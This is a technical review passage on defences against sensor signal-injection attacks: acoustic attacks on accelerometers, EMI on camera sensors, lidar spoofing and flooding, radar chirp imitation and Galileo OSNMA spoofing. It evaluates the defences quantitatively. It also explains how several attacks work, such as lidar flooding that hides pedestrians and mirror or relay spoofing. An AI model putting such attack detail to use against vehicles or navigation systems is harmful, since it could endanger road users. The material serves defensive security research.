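Unpredictable timing can also weaken a perturbation without switching anything off. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested 20 accelerometer models with sound at their resonant frequencies. The sound got past the filter and aliased into a false reading in 15 models, and uneven clipping in the amplifier created a steady offset in 13. The researchers proposed two sampling changes that counter aliasing and need only new software, if software controls when the ADC samples.

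Suppose an accelerometer resonates at 5,000 Hz and its ADC samples 1,000 times a second. A 5,000 Hz tone then aliases to 0 Hz, so the false acceleration looks constant. Randomised sampling delays each sample by a random time between 0 and 0.2 milliseconds, the length of one cycle of the tone. The samples then land at random points in the cycle, so the positive and negative errors tend to cancel. Genuine movement is usually much slower than the resonance, so it hardly changes during the delay.

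If the false wave has amplitude A, averaging M such samples leaves a typical error of

A / √(2M).

An attack that could have added a constant 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) leaves an error of about 0.1 g in an average of 50 samples, which takes 50 milliseconds. The attacker can no longer control the reading but can still make it noisy.

The other method, out-of-phase sampling, needs only two samples. The ADC takes them half a cycle apart, which is 0.1 milliseconds in this example. If the tone adds a to the first, it adds −a to the second, and their average is

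½[(s + a) + (s − a)] = s.

Trippel and colleagues tried both methods on two accelerometers while using sound to imitate a square wave of acceleration. Both methods greatly reduced the false wave, but they showed only traces from the two devices and did not measure a success rate.

Out-of-phase sampling works best if the designer knows the resonance precisely. If the samples are a time d apart, a tone of frequency F keeps |cos(πFd)| of its amplitude. Trippel and colleagues found that mounting one accelerometer inside a phone shifted its resonance by a few per cent. In the example, a shift from 5,000 to 5,200 Hz would let through about 6% of the tone's amplitude.

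A second resonance can be much worse. If the sensor also responds at 20,000 Hz, averaging two samples taken 0.1 milliseconds apart removes none of a tone at that frequency. The tone completes exactly two cycles between the samples, so both measure it at the same point in its cycle.

Randomised sampling can handle both frequencies if the range of delays is a common multiple of their cycle lengths, as 0.2 milliseconds is here. The formula that Trippel and colleagues give for several resonances, one divided by the least common multiple of the frequencies, appears to be a mistake. It would give a range of 0.05 milliseconds, which is only a quarter of a cycle at 5,000 Hz, so the errors would not cancel.

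As Trippel and colleagues acknowledge, neither method stops an attack through clipping, because the offset exists before the ADC takes a sample. Preventing such an attack still requires better hardware.

The attacks that Tu and colleagues published in 2018 adjust the sound to follow the slow false wave. Random delays over a whole cycle should defeat them, since each sample lands at an unrelated point and no slow wave appears. Out-of-phase sampling offers less protection, because its timing is regular and whatever part of the tone leaks through still aliases. An attacker could try to steer that remainder in the same way, but would need a louder sound.

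A defender can also expose the tone by sampling the same signal with two ADCs at different rates. A 5,003 Hz tone appears at 3 Hz in data taken 1,000 times a second, but at 497 Hz in data taken 1,100 times a second. A real 3 Hz vibration appears at 3 Hz in both. The comparison fails for a tone near a common multiple of the two rates, such as 11,003 Hz, which appears at 3 Hz in both. The designer therefore has to choose rates whose common multiples are far from the sensor's resonances.

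## Reference elements that should register nothing

On-off switching sets the true value s to zero only for brief moments. A designer can have the same advantage all the time by adding a reference element, a component that does not respond to s but still picks up the injected signal. Its output is

r = n + ga,

where n is its own noise and g is the share of the sensor's perturbation a that also appears in the reference. Without an attack, r is only noise, so anything well above the usual noise suggests an injection. The sensor keeps measuring throughout, and an attacker with fast reactions gains nothing because there is no silence to react to.

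The method depends on g, the fraction of the injected error a that also appears in the reference's reading r. If g is near zero, the reference registers almost nothing during an attack. If g is close to 1, the defender can also subtract r from the sensor's reading, which leaves an error of (1 − g)a plus some noise. For example, if an injection adds 3°C to the room thermometer and g is 0.9, the corrected reading is 0.3°C too high, plus noise. An attacker will look for a frequency, angle or position at which the reference picks up much less than the sensor does.

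### Dummy circuits

The antenna in Foo Kune's cancellation method was a reference of this kind, but the attack signal it picked up had a different shape from the one in the heart lead. In 2021, Tu, Tida and colleagues avoided most of this problem in *Transduction Shield* by making the reference a near copy of the sensor. They had found that radio waves could make a tyre pump read the pressure too low, so that a pump set to stop at 29.5 pounds per square inch kept pumping to 36.

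The dummy circuit has the same layout, amplifier and wire lengths as the sensor, sits beside it, and shares its power and ground lines. Only the transducer differs. An ordinary resistor can replace a temperature-sensitive one, and glue can block a microphone's opening. A radio wave induces similar voltages in both circuits, and their amplifiers distort them in similar ways. The dummy's output therefore resembles the perturbation rather than the radio wave that caused it.

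Tu and colleagues first tested a load cell, a force sensor whose resistance changes as it bends. The dummy was a second load cell with nothing pressing on it. Its output normally stayed within about 30 millivolts of a resting value, and they set the alarm to go off at a deviation of 250 millivolts. They transmitted from 1 metre away at frequencies from 10 to 1,000 MHz. The alarm detected the frequencies that disturbed the sensor most. Subtraction cut the largest error by about 90%, from 10.39 volts to 1.07, and cut the average error over the most vulnerable frequencies by about the same proportion, from 4.88 volts to 0.50.

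The wide margin prevents false alarms. But the correction starts only after an alarm, so an attacker's perturbation goes uncorrected if it changes the dummy's voltage by less than 250 millivolts.

In the microphone test, the dummy detected every session of injected tones, noise and speech. It picked up slightly less than the real microphone, so Tu and colleagues multiplied its output by 1.1 before subtracting it from the real microphone's output. This reduced the false signals to between about an eighth and a quarter of their original strength. A phone's voice assistant could not recognise a real command in the uncorrected recordings. After correction, it recognised the command every time against tones and noise, and most of the time against false speech.

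Correction fails when the injected signal saturates the circuit. In a test with a constant force on the load cell, the sensor and the dummy started from different voltages, and the error left after correction grew as the dummy neared saturation. Once the circuit saturates, the system can still raise an alarm but can't produce a reliable reading. Barua and Al Faruque list saturation and the physical distance between the two circuits as weaknesses of the method. Distance probably matters most near a transmitter, where the field can change over a few centimetres. Tu and colleagues excluded powerful transmitters at close range from their threat model. They suggest that manufacturers put both circuits in one package.

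Even a dummy that closely matches the sensor may not be enough. Many gyroscopes already contain a second, identical mass so that the chip can cancel unwanted vibration, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that ultrasound still affects these gyroscopes. A dummy also has to be vulnerable at the point where the attack enters. A resistor has no diaphragm, so it cannot reveal ultrasound or a laser that moves the diaphragm of the microphone next to it.

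Dummy circuits may work better than duplicate sensors against interference from the mains. Xiao and colleagues consider redundant sensors ineffective against such interference because the signal can travel along the wiring to all of them. Shared wiring helps a dummy circuit, which has to receive the attack to detect it.

### Duplicate converters

The earlier check with two ADCs that sample at different rates uses the same principle, because the difference between the frequencies they measure should be zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in *ADC-Bank* on accelerometers and gyroscopes from three manufacturers. Their program computes the spectrum of each ADC's data and treats mismatched peaks as a sign of attack. It can also use those peaks to estimate the injected tone's true frequency and remove its effects. They report that the method detected attacks on every sensor model they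 tested.

One test illustrates the earlier warning about common multiples. The *ADC-Bank* design calls for sampling rates with no common factor, but one set of tests used 280, 700 and 1,000 samples a second. One injected tone was at 25,135 Hz, which is 65 Hz below 25,200, a multiple of both 280 and 700. Both of those converters therefore show it at 65 Hz. The published results give 215 Hz for the slowest converter, but at 280 samples a second, 215 Hz and 65 Hz are indistinguishable. The tone could be detected only because the third converter showed it at a different frequency, 135 Hz.

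Like irregular sampling, duplicate converters do not help once an amplifier has turned the injected signal into speech or a steady offset. Within that limit, they are fairly easy to add. Xiao and colleagues suggest redundant parts inside one sensor as a simpler alternative to redundant sensors, which can require changes to both the circuit board and the control software.

### Monitors of the surroundings

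A device can also measure the sound, light or radio waves around it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe proposals for a tunable radio receiver that estimates interference, microphones that detect sound at the resonant frequency of a gyroscope or hard drive, and a check for light too strong to be genuine. Such monitors can therefore catch sound and light attacks that an electrical dummy would miss.

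The weakness of these monitors is that they measure what is near the sensor, not what gets into it. A walkie-talkie could trigger a radio monitor without affecting any reading, while a narrow laser beam could hit a microphone's opening and miss the light monitor beside it. Using these monitors to correct a reading is even harder. Tu and colleagues point out that nonlinear components in the circuit reshape a radio signal, so a recording of the original wave does not directly show what to subtract.

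### Black pixels in a camera

A dummy is impractical for a camera because an image sensor has millions of pixels and costs much more than a resistor. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, studied an older type of sensor whose pixels all share one output circuit. They note that a complete dummy would double the size and probably the price, and might still resonate at a different frequency from the real sensor. They suggest instead taking occasional frames at random times with the shortest possible exposure. Such a frame should be almost black, so a pattern in it would suggest interference. This needs only new software, but each test frame is useless as a picture. Bright sunlight could also cause false alarms, and so could dark current, the charge that builds up in a pixel without light.

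Many cameras already contain a better reference, the optically black pixels on their sensors. These are ordinary pixels under an opaque layer, and the camera uses them to measure its dark level and subtract it from the picture. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these pixels to detect EMI in CMOS sensors, the type in most cameras today.

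A CMOS sensor usually exposes and reads its picture one row at a time, which engineers call a rolling shutter. Each row goes to the processor as a packet that contains both ordinary and black pixels. While one row is being read, the next is already collecting light. A burst of interference aimed at row two can therefore also disturb row three, including the black pixels of both. If K is the value of a black pixel, the basic rule is to raise an alarm when

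K > θ,

where θ is a threshold just above the usual dark noise.

Most manufacturers do not give users access to the black pixels, so Zhang and colleagues covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and used their unprocessed values. They argue that these pixels differ from the built-in black ones only in the cover. This is reasonable, but the built-in pixels still need to be tested separately.

The experiments used interference at 25 to 100 MHz and 1 to 5 watts, transmitted from 5 to 20 centimetres away. They also varied the antenna's angle, the length of the cable between sensor and processor, the temperature and the duration of the signal. The standard deviation of the dark values averaged 1.5 in clean frames and 40.4 under attack, while the median rose only from 16.1 to 18.3. The interference thus changed a few pixels drastically and most very little, which explains why the standard deviation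 was a better sign of an attack than the mean or median.

Using the standard deviation of each frame's black pixels, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results:

| Sensor | Columns of black pixels | AUC | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 0.980 | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 0.991 | 1.2% |

Each sensor needed its own threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds from the same data on which they measured the errors, so the check may perform somewhat worse on new data. It took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A neural network made almost no errors but took 100 to 200 milliseconds, too long for a camera that produces a frame every 33 milliseconds.

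The number of black pixels also affects detection accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues compared raw values with a threshold on the OV5647, the equal error rate (EER) was 2.5% with 16 columns of black pixels and 10.8% with one. With 16 columns but only three or four rows, the EER was 18.8%.

### Attacks that the black pixels miss

At 20 centimetres, the interference left no visible stripes in the image and no measurable change in the black pixels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detector was right to raise no alarm, because the attack had no practical effect. But an image can look normal to a person and still mislead software. In one of Köhler's tests on the older type of sensor, barely noticeable noise cut the share of frames with a readable barcode to 1%.

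More generally, Zhang and colleagues argue that weak attacks are hard to detect but do little, while strong attacks do more but are easy to detect. They add that an attacker would have to fool every frame. With a miss rate of 2.7%, the chance of passing 30 frames in a row would be

0.027³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

This calculation treats the frames as independent, but the attacker, the power and the distance stay the same from one frame to the next. If the missed frames came mostly from a few settings that the detector handles poorly, an attacker who found one of those settings could go undetected for all 30 frames. In the extreme case where the detector always misses 2.7% of settings and always catches the rest, an attacker who picks a setting at random has a 2.7% chance of going undetected for the whole second. Some attacks may also need only a few frames.

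A precisely timed attack might avoid the black pixels. If a frame takes 33.3 milliseconds and has 1,944 rows, each row takes about 17 microseconds, of which the 16 black columns take about 0.1 microseconds. An attacker who paused for that long in every row could in principle corrupt only the picture data on the cable. This would be very hard without access to the video, which Köhler and colleagues say an attacker needs to synchronise with the readout. Zhang and colleagues did not test such an attack, and their shortest signal lasted 6.7 milliseconds, or about 390 rows.

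Black pixels also cannot see light, so they are no help against optical attacks on cameras.

### Testing the evasion formula

Zhang and colleagues also calculate how likely an attacker is to evade the basic rule. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise in a black pixel is at most x. If the attack adds δ to one black pixel in each of r rows, and the noise in different rows is independent, the chance that none of them exceeds the threshold is

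N(θ − δ)^r.

This shrinks exponentially as r grows. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but the way the paper sets the threshold is not. It uses θ = N⁻¹(ε), where ε is a small tolerance. If ε is 1%, only 1% of clean values are below the threshold, and the other 99% raise an alarm. To keep false alarms rare, the threshold has to be

θ = N⁻¹(1 − ε).

This is probably a slip in the notation, because the detector in the experiments clearly did not flag most clean frames.

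Checking more rows has a cost that the formula leaves out. A clean frame also has to pass in every row, so its false alarm rate is

1 − N(θ)^r.

The next table shows the effect for normally distributed noise and an attack that adds one standard deviation to every row. The two middle columns use a fixed threshold that flags 1% of clean rows. The last column uses a threshold that rises with the number of rows so that the detector always flags 1% of clean frames.

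| Rows checked | Clean frames flagged, fixed threshold | Attacks missed, fixed threshold | Attacks missed, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 83% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.006% | 72% |
| 1,944 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 53% |

With a fixed threshold, the detector seems to become nearly perfect mainly because it flags almost everything. When the false alarm rate is held at 1%, it still misses about half of these weak attacks after checking all 1,944 rows. If the attack instead adds two standard deviations to every row, the chance of evasion falls below one in a million. The exponential argument is therefore sound for strong attacks but gives little assurance about weak ones.

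The standard deviation rule misses a different kind of change, because adding the same amount to every black pixel does not alter their standard deviation. This may not matter much, since the camera subtracts the dark level from the picture, which removes most of a uniform shift.

### False alarms at 30 frames a second

An EER of 2.7% sounds low, but a camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. At that threshold, the detector would flag

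108,000 × 0.027 ≈ 2,900

clean frames every hour, or almost one a second. Even the best of the four sensors, at 0.9%, would produce about 970 false alarms an hour. A car that braked at each of them would be undriveable.

Raising the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms. If errors are independent, the chance that three particular clean frames are all flagged is 0.027³, or about 0.002%, which gives roughly two false alarms an hour. Requiring three frames delays the alarm by at least a tenth of a second and would usually miss an attack that affects only one or two frames. An attack lasting exactly three frames would set off the alarm about 92% of the time, again assuming independence.

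Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar filter, a majority vote over several frames, and calculate that 30 false alarms in a row are as unlikely as 30 misses. But errors in neighbouring frames may well have a common cause, such as a nearby radio or a sensor that has grown noisier with age. In the worst case, the 2,900 flagged frames could form one continuous alarm lasting about 97 seconds, and a rule that waits for three frames would hardly help. Zhang and colleagues found that the clean values were stable between 14 and 50°C, but they leave ageing to future work.

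A manufacturer could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks. If a single flagged frame raised an alarm, the detector could flag only about one clean frame in 2.6 million to average one false alarm a day. With the three-frame rule and independent errors, it could flag about one in 140. Measuring the first rate would take many millions of clean frames, and checking for runs of errors would take long recordings from cameras in ordinary use. Manufacturers are best placed to collect this data, since they would also have to build the check into the camera's firmware or give other developers access to the black pixels. Zhang and colleagues report that a leading sensor manufacturer and a large vendor in Asia confirmed that this is feasible.

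## Marking transmitted signals so that false ones can be rejected

A reference element reveals an injected signal only if the signal reaches it. With an active sensor, a designer can instead mark the transmitted signal and make the receiver reject anything without the mark. PyCRA's random silences are a very simple mark. A lidar can use a more detailed one because it can vary every pulse.

### How a lidar measures distance

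A lidar sends out a short laser pulse and measures the time t until the echo arrives. If c is the speed of light, the distance to the object is

d = ct/2,

where the division by two accounts for the journey out and back. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so each nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the distance. The echo from a car 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds, and a lidar with a range of 120 metres has to listen for 800 nanoseconds after each pulse.

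A simple lidar treats the strongest pulse in its detection window as the echo, whatever its source. If an attacker's pulse arrives 80 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar reports a point at 12 metres, even if the road is empty.

Some attackers wait for a pulse and send back a copy, which is a relay attack. If the attacker is at distance D and the equipment takes time δ to respond, the lidar reports

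d = D + cδ/2,

which is never less than D. To make an object appear closer than the attacker, the false pulse has to leave before the lidar's pulse arrives, so the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) did this with a Velodyne lidar that fired in a fixed sequence, so detecting one pulse revealed the timing of later ones.

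### Random firing times

A lidar can stop an attacker from predicting when it will fire by adding a random delay before each pulse. It times each echo from the actual moment of firing, so its own measurements stay correct. If the attacker aims for a false point at 12 metres but the lidar fires 30 nanoseconds later than expected, the false pulse arrives 50 nanoseconds after firing instead of 80, and the point appears at 7.5 metres. The delay is different for every pulse, so false points meant to form a car scatter along the lidar's lines of sight.

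Manufacturers introduced timing randomisation to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used nine lidars to study how well it resists deliberate attacks. On an older Velodyne model with fixed timing, they injected more than 6,000 false points in shapes of their choice, including a car and a person. They could not control the shape of the false points on any of the newer lidars they attacked, all of which had random timing or a pulse fingerprint.

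They also simulated a false car and recorded how often five object detectors reported it. With fixed timing, the detectors reported it in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing modelled on five real lidars, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. The benefit depended heavily on the detector's training data. One detector trained on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, still reported the false car every time, while the same type of detector trained by the developers of the Apollo driving system reported it only 10% of the time. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps it detect half-hidden cars but also makes false ones easier to create.

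The simulation seems to have assumed more randomness than the lidars had. Sato and colleagues measured the firing times and converted their spread into distance, getting standard deviations from 1.5 metres for the RoboSense Helios to 110 metres for the Leddar Pixell. These distances are twice what d = ct/2 gives for the reported times, so the correct figures are probably about 0.75 and 55 metres.

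### Pulse fingerprints

A lidar can mark its pulses with a fingerprint to distinguish their echoes from false signals. In the usual design, it sends two pulses for each measurement, separated by a secret gap that changes each time, for example from 300 nanoseconds to 480. Both pulses travel the same path, so their echoes arrive with the same gap, and the receiver ignores any pulse that isn't paired with another at that interval. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a more elaborate proposal from 2018, which varies the laser light using information from an encryption circuit.

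More pulses would make a fingerprint harder to imitate, but eye safety limits the total power a lidar can emit. Dividing the same power among N pulses gives each pulse 1/N of the power. The power returning from an ordinary object falls with the square of the distance, so the range shrinks by a factor of √N. A lidar with a range of 200 metres using one pulse would have a range of about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. Sato and colleagues suggest looking for codes that need fewer pulses, or using a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, which the eye tolerates much better.

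### Flooding the receiver

Random timing makes it hard to place a false object, but an attacker can erase a real one without knowing when the lidar fires. In high-frequency flooding, the attacker sends pulses so rapidly that at least one arrives in nearly every time window. These pulses are stronger than the real echo, so the lidar measures one of them instead. If the pulses are a time T apart, the reported distance is random and lies between zero and cT/2, where c is the speed of light. With pulses 500 nanoseconds apart, the points that formed a pedestrian could land anywhere up to 75 metres away, so the detector no longer finds a human shape.

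A fingerprint rejects most of these pulses, but some pairs match by accident. Suppose the receiver accepts any gap within 10 nanoseconds of the secret one, so that the range of acceptable gaps is 20 nanoseconds wide. A steady train of pulses 400 nanoseconds apart contains pairs separated by 400 nanoseconds, 800 nanoseconds and so on. If the secret gap varies widely enough, the chance that it lies within 10 nanoseconds of one of these values is 20/400, or 5%. In general, if w is the width of the acceptable range, the chance is

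P = min(1, w/T).

Pulses 100 nanoseconds apart match 20% of the time, and pulses 20 nanoseconds apart always match. A designer can reduce w, but if w is smaller than the ordinary timing error, the lidar starts to reject its own echoes.

### Tests of flooding on newer lidars

Sato and colleagues simulated a self-driving car approaching a stationary one at 40 kilometres an hour. The flooding began when the car came within a set distance, and they modelled its effect on measurements from real lidars:

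| Lidar | Protection | Collisions, flooding from 15 metres | Collisions, flooding from 18 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprint | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Sato and colleagues rate random timing as highly effective against both false objects and erased ones. The rating for erased objects looks too generous. Random timing reduced the chance that a detector would miss the stationary car in a single scan by 35% on average, but it did not prevent the simulated collisions.

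The fingerprint did much better, with no collisions in 70 trials at seven starting distances. It was much less effective against false objects, because about 100 false points could still get through, which is too few to hide a car but often sufficient to make a false one appear. In a simulation, this limit reduced the success of injected cars by only 3% on average.

In 2025, however, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, showed that denser pulses could defeat existing fingerprints. A laser that fires too often overheats and loses power, so its pulses no longer drown out the real echo. The researchers avoided this by flooding the lidar only while it was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In that part of the scene, they removed 96% of the points from the Hesai XT32 and 100% from the AT128, both of which use fingerprinting.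 Ordinary flooding had removed at most about 20%. An unpredictable scanning order might make this attack harder, but a lidar that scans by rotating can't change its order much.

They also tested flooding on a real car driving towards a pedestrian who stood beside the lane. At 60 kilometres an hour, with a Livox lidar that randomises its timing, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time at distances of 20 to 70 metres. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time at 20 to 40 metres.

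The road results for the fingerprinting AT128 are harder to interpret. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack made the detector miss the pedestrian every time at 40 to 70 metres, which is a clear effect. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without one. Sato and colleagues caused a real collision, in which a self-driving vehicle hit an inflatable car at about 5 kilometres an hour, but that vehicle used an older lidar with neither random timing nor a fingerprint.

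### A fingerprint in time and brightness

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, add a second secret to each pair of pulses. Their chip is designed to vary the ratio of the two pulses' strengths as well as the gap. If Δt is the secret gap and r the secret ratio, the receiver accepts a pair with measured values Δt′ and r′ only if

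|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are small tolerances.

A lidar can check echoes by the ratio of their strengths because both pulses in a pair lose the same fraction of their light before they return. If it sends pulses with strengths 5 and 3 and 1% of the light returns, the echoes have strengths 0.05 and 0.03, so their ratio is still 5 to 3. Flooding pulses of equal strength have a ratio of 1, so the lidar rejects them even if the gap between them is right. The comparison works only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light. If an attacker saturates the receiver, the genuine pair can also show the wrong ratio and be rejected.

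In their model, the attacker can send pulses with any timing and strength and may know how the defence works, but cannot predict the lidar's next gap and ratio.

To check the ratio, the chip must measure each pulse's height as well as its arrival time. Useful pulses arrive less than 1% of the time, so running an ADC continuously at the necessary speed would waste a lot of power. The chip instead briefly stores voltage samples taken one nanosecond apart and looks for a peak. It then digitizes only the three samples around the peak, which cuts the ADC's power use by 99%. The whole receiving circuit uses 3.1 milliwatts per channel, compared with 7.8 for a design from 2024.

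Samples a nanosecond apart would normally limit the distance resolution to 15 centimetres. The chip does better by fitting a parabola through the three voltages V_A, V_B and V_C. If the middle sample was taken at time t_B, the estimated peak time in nanoseconds is

t_B + (V_A − V_C) / [2(V_A − 2V_B + V_C)].

For voltages of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8, the peak comes about 0.17 nanoseconds after the middle sample, which changes the distance by 2.5 centimetres. Nonaka and colleagues report a resolution of 1 centimetre. A capacitor supplies energy to the transmitter's laser, and charging the capacitor for 100 to 1,000 nanoseconds sets the pulse strength between 10% and 100%.

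The prototype measured highly reflective targets at up to 120 metres and dark ones at up to 50 metres. Nonaka and colleagues then flooded it while it scanned a pedestrian 40 metres away. Every measurement failed without the fingerprint, and the pedestrian disappeared. With it, 73% were correct and the pedestrian was visible again. Both versions were correct every time without an attack.

This experiment tested only part of the defence. The researchers scanned the scene twice, with the laser at a different strength each time, and applied the brightness check to the recorded data afterwards. The chip has not yet sent pairs of pulses with a secret strength ratio and checked the echoes in real time. The researchers also tested only ordinary flooding, not the denser attack from 2025 or pulses of varying strength. A dense pulse train contains many pairs with the right gap, so an attacker who varied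 the pulse strengths at random might sometimes match the ratio too. The result is promising evidence that the brightness check helps, but the 73% figure may not hold against an adaptive attacker.

### Recovering echoes from full waveforms

A real echo often reaches the lidar even during a flooding attack, but the lidar loses it by keeping only the strongest peak of the waveform, the record of how much light arrived at each moment. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the full waveform to recover the echo.

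PULSAR-Net depends on the fact that many modern lidars fire several lasers at once, with a separate receiver for each. An attacker's beam is usually wider than the whole lidar, so every receiver records the same false pulses. Real echoes tend to differ between receivers because each laser points in a different direction.

The simplest way to remove a false pulse that reaches every receiver is to average the waveforms and subtract the average from each one. If four receivers record a false pulse of strength 8, the average is 8 and subtraction removes it. A real echo of strength 2 in one receiver raises the average by only 0.5, so 1.5 remains. But in tests on simulated attacks, this method recovered less than half of the points. Remnants of the false pulses were still strong enough to look like echoes, and subtracting the average weakened the real echoes. If all the lasers hit the same flat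 wall, their echoes arrive almost together, so subtraction removes most of their signal too.

PULSAR-Net instead uses a neural network to label each part of the waveform as background, real echo or attack. The software removes the parts labelled as attack and takes the strongest remaining peak. Yoshida and colleagues trained the network entirely on simulated waveforms, which they made from existing driving data by adding false pulses with random strengths and slightly random timing. On simulated test scenes with at least four simultaneous lasers, it placed 83% to 90% of the points within half a metre of their true distance, compared with about 3% without a defence.

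With only one laser at a time, PULSAR-Net still recovered about 68% of the points in the nuScenes scenes, but the object detectors scored less than 1 out of 100, so this was of little practical use. With 110 lasers at once, one detector scored 65.5, close to its 69.9 without an attack. Recovery was less complete on an older dataset, where the best detector scored about 56, compared with 75 without an attack.

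Yoshida and colleagues also tested the method on a real lidar with 96 simultaneous lasers, which they had developed with a major supplier. PULSAR-Net restored 92% of the vehicles that flooding had erased when the lidar was stationary, and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 kilometres an hour. The team had no recordings of the same drives without an attack, so some of the 27% it did not restore may have been vehicles the detector would have missed anyway.

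The network processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for a self-driving car but would put a heavy load on the car's computer. Yoshida and colleagues suggest running it only after another program has detected flooding. They did not study how often it creates objects that aren't there, or how a car would react to them. The method would fail against an attacker who could send different pulses to each receiver, but the attacker would have to aim several beams, each about a millimetre wide, at a moving lidar.

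### Relays and mirrors

A fingerprint shows that light came from the lidar, but not that it travelled directly to an object and back. A relay that returns an exact copy of each pair of pulses preserves the gap and the ratio. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that their chip needs an additional defence against relays. The marks still limit where a relay can make a false object appear. If the attacker cannot predict the next pulse, the object must appear in the same direction as the relay and at least as far away.

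An attacker can deceive a lidar with a mirror and no electronics. Suppose a mirror 10 metres from a lidar reflects its pulses onto a post 8 metres from the mirror, and the light returns by the same route. The lidar measures a path of 18 metres each way and reports a post 8 metres behind the mirror. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors both to add objects and to hide them. *MirrorGuard* (2026) points out that fingerprints cannot reveal the deception, because every pulse is genuine, and proposes checking the point cloud instead. A mirror changes the scene rather than injecting a signal, but better protection against injection may make mirrors more attractive to attackers. *MirrorDrift* (2026) gives the growing protection of modern lidars as a reason to use mirrors when attacking the maps that robots navigate by.

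### Randomised radar

Most car radars transmit chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. The echo arrives late, so its frequency is lower than the one the radar is transmitting at that moment. If the frequency rises by B over a time T, an object at distance d causes a difference of

f = (B/T) × (2d/c).

For a chirp that rises by 20 megahertz every microsecond, an object 30 metres away causes a difference of 4 megahertz.

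An attacker can imitate this echo with a similar chirp. If the radar always uses the same waveform, the attacker can learn it by listening, a problem that *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) examines. *Who is in Control?* (2020) proposes randomly changing the chirp's starting frequency, slope and phase (the position in the wave's cycle). If the radar switches to a slope of 22 megahertz per microsecond while the attacker continues at 20, the difference between the two signals' frequencies changes by 2 megahertz every microsecond. The false echo therefore spreads over many frequencies instead of forming a sharp peak.

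Random phases can also protect speed measurements, because a radar calculates speed from the change in phase between one chirp and the next. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) suggests giving the chirps secret starting phases, but warns that this could add errors to an already noisy measurement.

Designers have less freedom to vary the other properties. The radar can separate two objects only if their distances differ by at least about c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies the chirp covers. This is 15 centimetres for a 1 gigahertz chirp and 30 centimetres for a 500 megahertz chirp. A longer chirp makes the information less current. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) argues that randomisation is promising despite these drawbacks, but does not test this. As with lidar, a relay that returns the radar's own chirp preserves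 all the random changes.

### Signed satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver is passive, so it cannot mark the signal it measures, but the satellite can. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver works out its position from how long the signals took to arrive. A timing error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres.

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, authenticates these messages through a service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). An ordinary MAC would not be safe here, because every receiver would need the secret key and anyone with a receiver could then forge messages. OSNMA solves this by publishing each key late:

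1. The satellite broadcasts its message with a tag computed from a key that is still secret.
2. It broadcasts the key some time later.
3. The receiver checks that the key is genuine, recomputes the tag and compares the two.

To make the keys checkable, the operator starts with the last one and hashes it repeatedly, so that each key is the hash of the one released after it:

K₁ = hash(K₂), K₂ = hash(K₃), and so on.

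The satellites release K₁ first. When K₂ arrives, the receiver hashes it and checks that the result is K₁. An attacker who knows K₁ cannot compute K₂ from it. But once K₂ is public, anyone can use it to compute valid tags, so the receiver has to be sure that the message arrived before the satellites released K₂.

This makes the receiver's clock a target. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that first mislead the receiver about the time. An attacker can then replay old signals or forge new ones with keys that are already public, and both pass the check.

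A correct clock does not prevent every replay either. OSNMA authenticates the message's contents, but the receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that an attacker can keep the authentic message and change only the timing. If the attacker delays every satellite's signal equally, the receiver calculates the position of the antenna that captured the signals, along with a time that is slightly late. The attacker can choose another position by delaying each satellite's signal differently.

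Galileo began broadcasting OSNMA for public testing in November 2021, and the service was declared operational on 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo's services. EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* says that OSNMA helps receivers detect spoofing but doesn't prevent it or protect against jamming. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) describes plans to cover more of Galileo's data and to authenticate GPS messages too.

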